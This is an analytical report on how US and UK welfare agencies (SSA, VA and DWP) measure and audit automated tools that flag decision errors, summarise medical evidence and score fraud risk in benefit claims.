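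SSA said it would keep studying the flags and improving their accuracy. It also planned better training and clearer "messaging" about what each flag means, which it expected to "improve perceptions of accuracy". But the survey gives little sign that confusion was the main problem. Fifty-five users called the flags inaccurate, and only five of all 274 said they did not understand them, so at least 50 called the flags inaccurate without reporting that they were confused. Clearer messaging could still improve perceptions, because a user who thinks a flag means "this is an error" will call it wrong more often than one who thinks it means "check this passage". The flags' precision could stay the same, however, and if SSA then judged the program by another staff survey, it would record an improvement that had not happened.

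The audit itself became a channel for feedback, because the auditors passed the survey results on to the appeals office.

### The 31 percent reduction in flags

The auditors had recommended that SSA develop metrics for Insight, and the agency soon produced one. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Agency Actions After the Huntington Fraud Scheme* (2020), a report mainly about a corrupt judge, mentions an analysis in which SSA found a 31 percent reduction in quality flags.

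SSA compared decisions on which employees had used Insight with decisions on which they had not, rather than comparing the same offices before and after they adopted it. A decision written without Insight has no flags until someone runs the software on it, so SSA presumably ran it on both groups afterwards. The auditors do not give dates or the number of decisions, and they do not explain whether SSA measured flags per decision or the share of decisions with any flag.

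The most natural explanation for the drop in flags is that writers responded to them by fixing the errors. Glaze, who created Insight, and colleagues mention internal studies in which staff who used it corrected more problems during drafting. But the drop could also have several other causes.

The two groups may have contained different kinds of decision. SSA at first required writers to use Insight only on fully favourable decisions, for which it had also introduced a simpler template. If that rule still applied, the group written with Insight would have contained many short, favourable decisions, and the other group many long refusals. Longer texts give the software more to flag, whatever the writer did.

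SSA may also have changed the flags. If it removed or narrowed an unreliable check before running the program on the second group, the count would fall without any change in the writing. Running the same version on every decision would rule this out, but the auditors do not say whether SSA did so.

Writers can also clear a flag without fixing the error. In the warehouse worker's case, a writer could delete the fifty-pound figure from the description of her old job. That would remove the contradiction and the flag, but the refusal would still be wrong, and an appeals analyst would have a harder time spotting the mistake. A writer may do this without being dishonest, because they believe the flag is false and just want to get rid of it.

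Even if writers fixed a real error every time, 31 percent fewer flags would not mean 31 percent fewer errors. Suppose a batch of decisions contains 300 errors, and Insight flags 100 of them and nothing else. If writers correct 31 of the flagged errors, 269 errors remain, a reduction of about 10 percent. The number of flags is a poor measure of Insight's effect because both counts being compared leave out any error it cannot detect.

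If the two groups were otherwise alike and SSA counted the flags in finished decisions, writers who used Insight left 69 of every 100 flags unresolved. If all the flags had been as precise as the two that SSA studied, about 86 of the 100 would have been correct, and writers would have left at least 55 correct flags unresolved. Many flags may have been false or immaterial, and writers may have been right to ignore them. Or writers may have been unable to act on them, because they draft to the judge's instructions and have no authority to change a finding. Eight hearings users said that judges should use Insight themselves.

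A blind review of a sample from both groups could have narrowed down these explanations, but the auditors mention none.

### What became of the recommendations

By March 2021 the Social Security Administration (SSA) had probably closed all three recommendations from the 2019 Insight audit, which covered metrics, compulsory use by appeals analysts and a policy review of the flags. *Status of Open Government Accountability Office and Office of the Inspector General*, which accompanied SSA's budget request for fiscal year 2022, lists recommendations that were more than a year old and still open. The Insight audit, dated 19 April 2019, is not on the list, where the inspector general's entries run in date order and go straight from 29 March to 15 May 2019.

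A closed recommendation does not show what the agency did. The policy review mattered most for the accuracy of the flags. In the 2019 audit, SSA said that it had no immediate plans to consult the policy office about existing flags, but also that it planned a policy review of the flags that fiscal year. The missing entry makes it likely that some review took place, but this is unconfirmed. The auditors' 2020 report mentions only the new metrics, and neither it nor their later report on the hearings backlog describes a policy review, its findings or any flag that SSA corrected as a result. The review's effect on the flags is therefore unknown.

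SSA could satisfy the recommendation on compulsory use by deciding either way, and the auditors' later reports do not say which it chose.

The metrics appear to have fallen short of what the auditors wanted. The auditors had said SSA would need to track cases sent back on appeal, but the 31 percent figure counts flags. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Hearings Backlog and Average Processing Times* (2023) covers 45 initiatives in SSA's plan for reducing the hearings backlog, including the expansion of Insight. SSA had no adequate measure of how 42 of them affected the backlog or processing times. The auditors also repeated their 2019 finding that the agency was not regularly tracking whether Insight met its goals.

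SSA replied that it had started many of the initiatives at once, which made their effects hard to separate, and that collecting the data could use up the time an initiative saved. The second point is somewhat convincing where staff would have to record each saving by hand, but less so for Insight, because the hearing offices had been able to see each employee's use of the program since April 2018 and could have matched those records to later appeals.

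SSA may have done more about the complaint that flags arrived too late. In 2019 it planned to build Insight into all compatible decision templates during the following fiscal year. By January 2024 it described Insight as a source of "real-time alerts" that let staff fix problems before a case moves to the next employee or to the claimant. If writers now see flags while still drafting a paragraph, they should have less finished text to rewrite. SSA has not published a new survey on whether hearings staff still find that Insight slows them down.

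## Evidence summaries for US veterans' disability claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a system called Automated Decision Support to collect the evidence a caseworker needs to decide a disability claim, whereas Insight checks a decision after someone has written it. The VA system searches a veteran's records and lists what it finds on a summary sheet. A caseworker must still read the file and decide the claim.

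VA's main motive is speed. A file can run to thousands of pages. Paul Shute, who used to direct VA's benefits automation, told the military news outlet The War Horse that making the decision is one of the quickest parts of a claim.

### How the software builds a summary

The software retrieves the veteran's VA treatment records and the documents in the electronic claims folder. It converts scanned pages, some of them handwritten, into text, then searches the text for terms associated with the claimed condition. For high blood pressure, it searches for items such as readings and drug names. The *Automated Decision Support (ADS) Quick Reference Guide* (2022) lists the four sections of a sheet: places of military service, evidence that bears on the rating rules, other medical evidence, and relevant documents that the software could not review.

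Like a flag, a summary sheet directs the caseworker's attention and can omit what matters. The same measures apply, with precision measured over the entries on the sheet and recall over the relevant evidence in the file. Low recall may do more harm with a summary, because a caseworker may be tempted to read the sheet instead of the file, while someone who uses Insight has to write or read the whole decision anyway. The list of documents that the software could not review gives some protection, but it does not cover readings that the software missed in documents it did review.

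### The 2023 audit of blood pressure claims

VA first used the system in December 2021, at its office in Boise, Idaho, for veterans who claimed that their service-related high blood pressure had worsened. VA rates each disability from 0 to 100 percent and bases payment on the rating. VA started with high blood pressure because the criteria for rating it are objective.

Auditors from the department's internal watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), reviewed two random samples of these claims. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) gives these results:

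| Claims completed | Claims sampled | Deficient sheets | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to May 2022 | 30 of 97 | 11 (37%) | 8 (27%) |
| June to September 2022 | 30 of 86 | 17 (57%) | 8 (27%) |
| Both periods | 60 of 183 | 28 (47%) | 16 (27%) |

The deficient sheets left out or wrongly listed blood pressure readings or prescribed drugs. One included a reading dated 1902, decades before the veteran was born, and presented several oxygen levels as blood pressures. Some gave readings without context a caseworker needs, such as the veteran being in an emergency room at the time. Others listed the same evidence twice. This matters because the rating depends on the predominant blood pressure, meaning the most common or prevailing one, and a high reading that appears twice may look more typical than it is.

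The auditors counted deficient sheets rather than wrong entries, so their figures don't measure precision or recall. A long sheet with one bad entry could count the same as a sheet that missed half the evidence. The rise from 37 to 57 percent could be due to chance, because the samples were small.

The 27 percent rate of wrong decisions is uncertain for the same reason. Allowing for chance, the true rate for claims handled this way could be from about 17 to 39 percent. For the 183 claims themselves, the range is slightly narrower, about 19 to 37 percent, because the auditors checked a third of them. The auditors did not review similar claims that caseworkers decided without the software, so the figure does not show whether the software made decisions better or worse.

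### Why the decisions were wrong

The auditors found that 27 percent of decisions were wrong and 47 percent of sheets were deficient. They traced the deficient sheets mainly to the technology and the wrong decisions mainly to the project's guidance. Two accounts misread the audit. *Automating The Backlog* (2025), an article on military claims, describes the 27 percent as the share of records with errors when software extracted the medical evidence, and The War Horse reports that the software's faults led to wrong decisions.

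In December 2021 a project leader emailed the Boise office that one blood pressure reading was enough to decide a claim if it fitted the other evidence and nothing suggested the veteran was in distress at the time. VA's manual requires three readings in a disability examination for these claims, and ratings must reflect the veteran's overall condition. In February 2022, at the project's request, VA changed the manual so that caseworkers could skip the examination if the evidence was "otherwise adequate for rating purposes", but it did not define "adequate". Caseworkers on the project told the auditors that they would decide an automated claim differently from an ordinary one.

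One veteran's records contained a single reading from the relevant year, and the caseworker left the rating unchanged without ordering an examination. The auditors concluded that VA had refused the increase prematurely, a mistake that even a flawless summary sheet would not have prevented.

The best evidence for the auditors' explanation is a VA review from early 2023. National quality staff examined 35 automated cases that caseworkers had rated on a single reading and found that 27 needed correction. The auditors' samples also fit this explanation, since wrong decisions stayed at eight while deficient sheets rose from 11 to 17.

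Still, the sheets misled some caseworkers. In one case, the sheet listed two readings, one high enough for an increased rating. The treatment records contained a third reading from the same day, which was too low. The caseworker wrongly raised the rating, apparently using only the two readings on the sheet, which looks like automation bias. The auditors do not report how many of the 16 wrong decisions happened this way. However, since only 16 decisions were wrong, at least 12 of the 28 deficient sheets must have been followed by a correct decision, either because the caseworker made up for the fault or because it did not affect the outcome.

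Whether a decision based on one reading is wrong depends partly on the standard used to judge it. One VA quality reviewer cited such a decision as an error, while another passed a similar one. VA's lawyers advised in December 2022 that the law does not prohibit relying on a single reading. VA's compensation policy office then obtained a medical opinion that one reading was not enough, and in January 2023 the offices involved agreed that VA policy requires three. VA accepted the auditors' findings on the decisions but maintained that the project's guidance had been a correct interpretation of the law.

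### How an internal review reached 100 percent

Starting in June 2022, VA's local quality staff reviewed the sheets for 167 of the 183 claims, including most of the sheets the auditors had sampled. The project reported that all the reviewed sheets were accurate.

Project leaders could not explain the difference when the auditors first asked, but VA explained it in its formal reply. The local reviewers had found deficiencies and referred them to the project office, which counted an error only if the automation logic was technically faulty. If the software followed its rules but missed a reading, the sheet still counted as accurate. The auditors measured whether the sheet itself was correct, which is what a caseworker needs to know. Problems with the sheets had appeared in the project's own documents since January 2022, but project leaders did not question the perfect score.

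A contractor then took over the reviews. By January 2023 it had examined 37 sheets and found errors on every one. The errors were similar to those the auditors had found, but the audit does not explain why the contractor's rate was so much higher than 47 percent. The contractor may have counted smaller faults or checked longer sheets.

VA's ordinary quality reviews check decisions in random samples of all claims, and those samples had included only three of the project's 183. Reviewers found no errors in the three, but that is weak evidence of accuracy. If 27 percent of the project's decisions were wrong, three chosen at random would still all be correct about 39 percent of the time.

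VA replied that its own reviewers had found 97 percent of rating decisions on high blood pressure accurate, compared with about 95 percent of decisions made without automation. VA does not say how many decisions either figure is based on. The auditors had found only 73 percent correct.

### VA's reply and later corrections

VA objected that the auditors had tested an early prototype in a controlled setting with few users, while VA was still hiring staff for the new office in charge. It had first hoped for a sheet with everything needed to decide a claim. When it found that the software could not reliably read every document, it settled for a tool that helps caseworkers find some of the evidence. A spokesman later told Fox News that VA had "dramatically improved the automation process" since then.

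VA is right that results from 2022 are weak evidence about the current software. But the prototype was used on real veterans' claims, and some of those veterans received the wrong rating or were wrongly refused, so it needed at least as much checking as a finished product. VA also rejected the auditors' proposal to link its checks on the summary sheets with the accuracy of final decisions, arguing that there was "no direct link" between the technology and accurate decisions. Yet in the same reply, VA said it was confident that the technology would make decisions more accurate, a belief it cannot test without studying the link.

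The changes that VA dates came after the last claim in the auditors' samples:

- In November 2022 it added surrounding text to the entries, so that a caseworker can tell a diagnosis from a note such as "Veteran reports no hypertension". The examples it showed the auditors still did not reveal whether a reading came from a time of distress.
- In February 2023 it began to draw VA treatment records from a single file, to remove duplicates.

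VA's contracts also require vendors to interpret typed text with 95 percent accuracy and handwriting with 85 percent. A vendor that meets these targets could still produce many sheets with errors. If the typed target applied to each entry and errors were independent, about 64 percent of sheets with 20 typed entries would contain at least one error.

VA OIG closed its recommendation on guidance in November 2024 and the one on quality checks in September 2025. On 17 December 2025, it closed the last two, which covered the accuracy of the sheets and the measurement of processing times. The auditors published no new test of the sheets, so the current error rate is unknown.

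Meanwhile, VA has greatly expanded the system. The War Horse reported in May 2026 that it covered more than 170 diagnostic codes, the numbers VA assigns to medical conditions. A result for blood pressure may not hold for conditions that are assessed less by measurement, such as mental illness. Any accuracy test would also soon be out of date, because VA updates the software often. Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, told a House committee that updates come every six to eight weeks, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026).

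Devlin also described screens that show a caseworker when a requirement of a claim "has been satisfied". Unlike a list of readings, these screens present a conclusion, which a caseworker might accept without checking the evidence. VA had also planned a tool that would propose a rating for a caseworker to approve, but a spokesman told The War Horse that the department had paused it indefinitely. Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026) describes another planned tool, which would index a veteran's health and service records, including evidence of how severe a condition is and whether it is connected to service. Thomas (2026), chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, warned Congress in the testimony *VA Disability Benefits* that generative AI may make errors harder for users and VA to detect, because even its designers may not fully understand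 how it produces its output.

### Accuracy rates in 2026 and what caseworkers say

VA publishes accuracy rates for disability decisions as a whole. In spring 2026, reviewers found that about 94 percent of individual medical issues were decided correctly, against a target of 98 percent, and about 84 percent of whole claims. At the House hearing in April, Democrats cited the 84 percent figure. VA prefers the 94 percent figure because a single mistake makes a whole claim count as wrong. The two figures are consistent, since a claim with three issues will be entirely right about 83 percent of the time if 94 percent of issues are right and errors occur independently.

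Both rates include claims that caseworkers decided without Automated Decision Support, so neither measures the software itself. The rate for issues was close to 97 percent in early 2022, fell to 90 percent around the end of 2024 and has since partly recovered. Over the same period, VA expanded the software, hired thousands of new caseworkers and received a surge of claims under a new law on toxic exposure, so the changes in the rate do not show the software's effect.

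The evidence on caseworkers' opinions of the tool comes mainly from interviews. Caseworkers on the 2022 project told the auditors that the sheet was less helpful than they had expected, because they had to verify it and it lacked some of the evidence they needed. They also saw a risk that they would rely on it alone, despite a printed warning that it did not cover every source. Jason Anderson, who left his job as a VA caseworker in May 2025, told The War Horse that the system was "really hit or miss". He said it helped him process more claims, but he often had to find what it had missed or fix an error, and he was not sure it had improved quality.

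These views come from one former caseworker and an unstated number of current ones, so they cannot show how common such problems are. In April 2023 VA sent a questionnaire to 142 users and received 78 replies, but the auditors' report does not include the answers. VA does not appear to have published them or any other systematic survey of staff opinion on the tool, so there appears to be no figure comparable to the 80 percent of Insight users who called its flags accurate.

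### Warnings, a faulty calculator and automatic decisions

VA's rating program also displays warnings that work as issue flags, for example when a caseworker seems to be counting the same symptoms under two disabilities. Caseworkers can override a warning, or change the result of a built-in calculator, if they give a reason. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that they did this 50,800 times in six months of 2024. From a sample of 244, the auditors estimated that about 5,200 overrides were unwarranted, so caseworkers were right to overrule the software about nine times in ten. Because the auditors sampled only overrides, they could not measure how often caseworkers accepted a wrong warning.

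VA's internal reviewers judged that about 64 percent of the overrides they checked on one calculator were accurate, while the auditors found all 24 in their sample warranted. The audit does not explain the difference. VA stopped routinely reviewing overrides in 2019, after finding that most were correct. But a correct override often means that the software was wrong, so VA lost a useful source of feedback on its warnings. It has now agreed to resume the reviews.

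VA OIG's *VBA's Special Monthly Compensation Calculator* (2025) examined a tool that calculates extra payments for severe disabilities. The auditors tested hand-picked combinations of disabilities, so their results do not give an overall accuracy rate. But the errors were easier to establish than in the blood pressure claims, because the law sets the payment for each combination and an older version of the calculator gave the right answer every time. For a veteran with severe sight loss in both eyes, the newer version showed no extra payment, which would have cost the veteran $1,153.65 a month. VA could not determine what had caused the errors or when they began, because it had converted the calculator's rules in 2023 and no longer had the old ones. It disabled the newer version in October 2024. The auditors could not determine how many caseworkers had relied on it.

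Software grants some claims for death benefits, paid to the survivors of veterans who died from a service-related condition, without a caseworker checking the result. It sends claims that don't meet its rules to staff. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers a sample of 160 automatic grants. The evidence supported most of them, but none listed it properly, and nine involved a wrong payment. The auditors' central estimate is that about 5 percent of such grants led to wrong payments, though they cautiously report at least 2 percent. This is much lower than the 27 percent for blood pressure decisions, but the rates are not comparable because the software decides only the death claims that fit its rules.

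VA's internal checks had a similar weakness to the project's review of summary sheets. The checklist for automatic decisions focused on whether the software had followed its rules and was right to grant the benefit, and left out much of what the law requires in the letter to the survivor. An analyst had reported the missing evidence in April 2020, but VA closed the report the same month without changing the software. The auditors checked 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors. VA maintains that its automatic decisions comply with the law but has agreed to improve the letters and revise the checklist. VA OIG closed its recommendation on the checklist in July 2026, but its recommendation to correct the automatic process was still open in August.

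## The fraud-risk model for Universal Credit advances in Britain

New claimants of Universal Credit can wait up to six weeks for their first payment. Someone who cannot cover the rent in the meantime can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance, a loan of up to the estimated first payment. The loan is repaid through deductions from later payments. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

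Since 2021/22, DWP has used a machine-learning model to choose which advance requests a caseworker should check for fraud before payment. DWP hides the model's risk flags from the caseworkers who decide on these requests, whereas staff at SSA and VA can see what their software has found.

### From request to referral

Before the pandemic, every advance required a face-to-face meeting with a caseworker. In a data protection assessment of the model, DWP attributes a rise in advances fraud during the pandemic to the lack of meetings. There had already been 97,780 suspected cases by the end of 2019. The usual estimate of their value, £98 million to £147 million, is that count multiplied by an assumed £1,000 or £1,500 per advance.

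DWP trained the model on past claims that fraud investigators had judged fraudulent or genuine. For each new advance request, the model uses details of the claim to calculate a probability of fraud. If the probability is high, DWP sends the request to a caseworker, a step it calls a referral. The caseworker reviews the evidence and approves or refuses the advance. If the probability is low, DWP normally pays the same day, unless another fraud control stops the request. A claimant who is refused an advance can ask again, and DWP decides the Universal Credit claim separately.

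DWP keeps the threshold between high and low scores secret. In the public record it released in December 2025, it also withheld the model's design, its training data and how often it is used. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 withheld fields. DWP says fraudsters could exploit the missing details.

### What the blind referral guards against

Caseworkers see no score and do not know which referrals come from the model. DWP mixes these referrals with a comparison group that includes randomly picked requests for advances that the model scored as low risk. Answers to freedom of information requests, collected in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), confirm that caseworkers do not know about these random checks.

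If caseworkers could see the model's scores, they might treat an unclear bank statement as a sign of fraud when an applicant for an advance has a high score, but accept the same statement from someone with a low score. Hiding the scores prevents this automation bias and stops it from inflating the model's measured precision.

Because the queue includes low-risk requests, caseworkers have a reason not to assume that everyone in it is a suspect. DWP also learns something from these requests about the fraud that the model misses, which partly remedies verification bias.

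The protection is incomplete because a caseworker still knows that DWP has stopped this request while paying most others automatically, and may be suspicious for that reason alone. That suspicion would be reasonable if only a few of the referrals were low-risk, but DWP does not publish the proportion. Hiding the model's reasoning also prevents the caseworker from going straight to the detail that raised the score and clearing it up.

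Neither the public record nor DWP's fairness assessment of the model includes any staff views. A survey like the one at SSA could not measure how accurate caseworkers think the model is, because they cannot tell which referrals it made. DWP could still ask them whether they have enough time and evidence to decide well. It could also give the same requests to two caseworkers separately and count how often they disagree. This would be useful because DWP judges the model against caseworkers' decisions.

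### When a referral counts as correct

DWP's *UC Advances Model*, a fairness assessment published in July 2025, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refused payment, and describes such requests as "confirmed to be fraudulent".

A refused advance does not prove fraud. DWP told one of the requesters in Currie and Spring's collection that the model flags claims as having a high risk of "incorrectness", not for fraud investigation. If a caseworker refused an advance because the claimant could not produce a document in time, the refusal would count as a fraud found by the model, even though nobody had proved fraud.

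The model is judged by caseworkers' decisions, so their mistakes can make it look better or worse than it is. It may also have learned from earlier mistakes. DWP's data protection assessment lists a risk that the past records used to train it contain "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies and mistakes".

DWP could look for wrong refusals by checking what later happened to the claimants it turned down. If many of them went on to prove their identity and receive Universal Credit, or got an advance on their second attempt, some of the refusals were probably mistakes. The fairness assessment does not include this check.

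### What "2.9 times more effective" means

DWP reports that caseworkers refuse requests the model marks as high-risk at 2.9 times the rate they refuse requests in a random comparison sample. It does not publish either rate, so the model's precision is unknown. The ratio would be the same if caseworkers refused 29 percent of high-risk requests and 10 percent of the sample, or 2.9 percent and 1 percent. In the first case the model would stop about two and a half genuine claimants for every refusal, and in the second about 33.

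DWP's description of the comparison sample is also unclear. It combined random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, with every request counting equally, a ratio of 2.9 is impossible because the maximum is 2. For example, if caseworkers refused 20 percent of high-risk requests and no low-risk ones, they would refuse 10 percent of the mixed sample, and the ratio would be exactly 2. Any refusals among the low-risk requests would bring it below 2.

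DWP must therefore have used another method. It may have weighted the results to match the real mix of requests, or sampled the two groups at the same rate, such as one in every hundred requests from each. Either method would make the sample represent all scored requests, which is the right basis for comparison. The assessment doesn't state which method DWP used.

### Who the model refers

The assessment also compares groups of claimants on how likely the model is to refer their requests and how likely those referrals are to be correct, meaning that a caseworker refused the advance. DWP gives both measures as ratios to a comparison group, so 1 means no difference.

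| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
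| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49.24 is for people aged 66 and over, who made up 0.1 percent of the requests. They can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or when moving from the older tax credits. DWP advises caution about the result because the numbers are small.

The figures for ages 55 to 65 are more reliable and still large. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and caseworkers refuse 20 of those and approve 80. At the published ratios, the model would refer 280 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, and caseworkers would refuse about 32 and approve 248. For the older group, the model would stop about 1.6 times as many requests that caseworkers then refuse, but about three times as many that they then approve.

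DWP generally explains such gaps by saying that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request can resemble the genuine ones from a particular group. Currie and Spring report that the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, made a similar point in 2023, that fraudsters tend to say they are over 25 because the benefit is then higher. This could explain why the model refers more requests from an age group, but it cannot easily explain why those referrals are correct less often, since a group that fraudsters often imitate should produce more refusals.

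The low rate of correct referrals among older people may mean that the model exaggerates their risk, but it could also arise if their scores cluster just above the threshold while younger claimants' scores are spread further up. DWP could find out by comparing how often it refuses older and younger claimants with the same score.

The model's referrals are correct about as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. This is some evidence that the model isn't overestimating the risk of non-UK nationals, provided that caseworkers treat both groups alike. But even with equal precision, the model would stop more acceptable requests from non-UK nationals. With the same invented starting figures, it would stop about 183 per 10,000, compared with 80 per 10,000 for UK nationals.

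The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model in August 2026. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepts, based on classified information from DWP, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That does not explain the 2.27 figure. A model can refer more people from one group without using nationality if it uses another factor that differs between the groups.

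DWP judges fairness mainly by whether the two ratios fall on the same side of 1, which is too weak a test. It calls the outcome for couples "good" because both ratios are below 1, but a referral of a couple is correct only about a quarter as often as a referral of a single claimant. On the invented figures, for every 10,000 requests from couples, the model would stop about 79 acceptable ones to find 4 that caseworkers refuse. For every 10,000 from single claimants, it would stop 80 to find 20.

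Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could examine. Fewer than 70 percent of the claimants whom the model referred had answered DWP's optional equality questions, so DWP did not use the answers. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That slightly overstates the problem, because DWP could survey a sample of referred claimants, but for now nobody can say how the model treats people of different ethnic groups.

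### A rough estimate of precision and recall

In December 2025, DWP's most senior official gave the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, the first figures on the model's results. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025) reports that caseworkers refused around 7,000 of its referrals over three years, saving less than £5 million. These figures and the ratios in the fairness assessment make it possible to estimate the missing numbers.

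The model's recall, which is the share it refers of the requests that caseworkers would refuse, is 2.9 times what random selection would achieve with the same number of referrals. If it refers 1 percent of all requests, it finds 2.9 percent of those that caseworkers would refuse, compared with 1 percent for random selection.

DWP does not publish the share of requests that the model refers, but the odd figure for people aged 66 and over limits how high it can be. DWP referred their requests at 49.24 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44. Since it cannot have referred more than 100 percent of the older group's requests, the rate for people aged 35 to 44 was at most about 2 percent. Given the other age ratios, and because people aged 35 to 44 are the largest group, the share for all claimants was at most about 4 percent.

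Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, a press release from a civil liberties group, puts the number of requests scored at almost a million a year. If the number is one million, and caseworkers refuse about 2,300 of the model's referrals each year, the results are:

| Share of requests referred | Referrals a year | Precision | Recall | Referrals approved a year |
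|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 23% | 3% | 7,700 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 12% | 6% | 17,700 |
| 4% | 40,000 | 6% | 12% | 37,700 |

These figures are rough because the refusals are a three-year average and the ratios come from a single year. They also depend on caseworkers' decisions being correct. The model may refer less than 1 percent of requests, in which case its precision would be higher and its recall even lower. But caseworkers would then refuse more than 8 percent of all requests if they checked them all. That is hard to reconcile with DWP's estimate that fraud and error in 2024/25 came to at most £60 million of the £800 million it paid, unless other controls stop many of the bad requests that the model misses.

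The model therefore probably misses about 90% or more of the requests a caseworker would refuse, and most of the people it stops are probably entitled to their advance. It can still be useful even though a tool that refers few requests cannot have high recall. Low precision is easier to accept when a false positive makes the claimant wait a day than when it denies them a benefit.

DWP has the data to replace this estimate with a measured figure. It reviews the randomly selected low-risk requests partly to "monitor false negatives", the fraudulent requests that the model lets through. Yet Schofield told the committee that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. Perhaps the low-risk sample is too small for that. DWP could still publish the sample's size and the number of refusals in it, with a margin of error.

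### The savings and the department's case

DWP defends the model on three main grounds. It says that a person always makes the decision and that checking only the riskiest requests spares everyone else a check. It also says that the delay for genuine claimants is short, because requests that the model refers and a caseworker approves have a median wait of one day, while requests that no control stops are paid the same day.

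The first point is stronger here than in most systems, because caseworkers cannot defer to a score that DWP hides from them. But the model alone selects which claimants to stop, so its errors affect them before a caseworker sees their requests.

The median delay is reassuring only about the typical case. Half of the approved claimants waited a day or more, and DWP does not say how long the slowest cases took. The figure also excludes claimants whom a caseworker wrongly refused, who had the most to lose. Currie and Spring report that in December 2023 the Public Accounts Committee asked DWP to consider how its models delay or reduce legitimate claims, how many people this affects and whether it falls on particular groups. The median wait is a partial answer to the first question, but DWP has not published the number of people delayed.

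Savings of under £5 million over three years are small next to the fraud that led DWP to build the model. DWP says the model "contributed to more than halving" the scale of the problem, but its contribution appears minor given these savings. Schofield attributes a much larger effect to DWP's controls as a whole. The size of the overall fall is also uncertain, because DWP's estimated ranges of £20 million to £85 million for 2021/22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024/25 overlap.

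It is unclear whether the model has saved more than it cost, and DWP did not answer when Trendall's colleagues asked. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* gives a National Audit Office figure of around £70 million over three years, but that covers all of DWP's advanced analytics. On the rough estimates above, the savings come to at most £167 per referral if the model refers 1 percent of requests, and £42 if it refers 4 percent. That money has to cover the caseworker's time as well as the model. Some of the savings may also not be real, because a genuine claimant whom DWP refused would have repaid the loan.

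Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the small savings raise questions about whether the model is proportionate. The model may also deter fraud, since people who expect a check may not try it, but DWP has published no measurement of deterrence by the model alone.

### Slow disclosure and the promised retraining

The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that DWP's own tests had found some evidence of bias towards older claimants before it launched the model. A second analysis, in February 2024, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" and did not publish the analysis. The Public Law Project obtained it through a freedom of information request.

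The July 2025 assessment reached a similar conclusion, that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination. But it acknowledged that, for some age groups, the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect". DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, and then measure them again. DWP made this promise 17 months after the February 2024 analysis and kept using the model in the meantime.

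A House of Commons report in November 2022 warned that secrecy about data analytics could erode public trust, and in 2025 the Public Accounts Committee criticised DWP for still not releasing its fairness results. In *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, the charity Public Law Project called an earlier DWP report to Parliament on the impact of its analytics "weak compliance" with the committee's request. Big Brother Watch wants DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. DWP argues that disclosure would help fraudsters. This is a reasonable concern about the data the model uses, but a much weaker reason to withhold the model's precision, because fraudsters would learn little from the share of referrals that caseworkers refuse.

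As Trendall understood it, DWP was planning by April 2026 to report on the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment". The permanent secretary wrote to the committee about that assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September. To establish that the retraining fixed the problem, DWP would need to show that the ratios for older claimants and non-UK nationals have moved closer to 1 without a fall in the model's overall precision.

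In October 2026, Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share DWP had upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. The answers would have given the model's precision, but *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026), which records the exchange, contains none of these numbers. Lilian Greenwood replied for the government that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with DWP's view that a caseworker's review of an advance is not a fraud investigation. But when DWP measures the model's success, it counts a refusal after that review as confirmed fraud.

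### Housing Benefit and Targeted Case Reviews

DWP also scores existing claims for Housing Benefit, an older benefit that helps with rent. Under the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative, it sends high-scoring claims to local councils, whose staff ask the claimants for evidence and check whether the award is right. The Guardian reported in June 2024 that only about a third of the claims flagged over three years were wrong, compared with 64 percent in a pilot. The checks included more than 200,000 people whose awards were correct.

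One correct flag in three may be better than the advances model achieves, but the two tools look for different things. A Housing Benefit award can be wrong because of an honest mistake or a change the claimant forgot to report, and such errors are more common than deliberate fraud. The fall in precision since the pilot is more instructive, because it shows why an agency should keep measuring precision after launch, as DWP did here, instead of relying on trial results.

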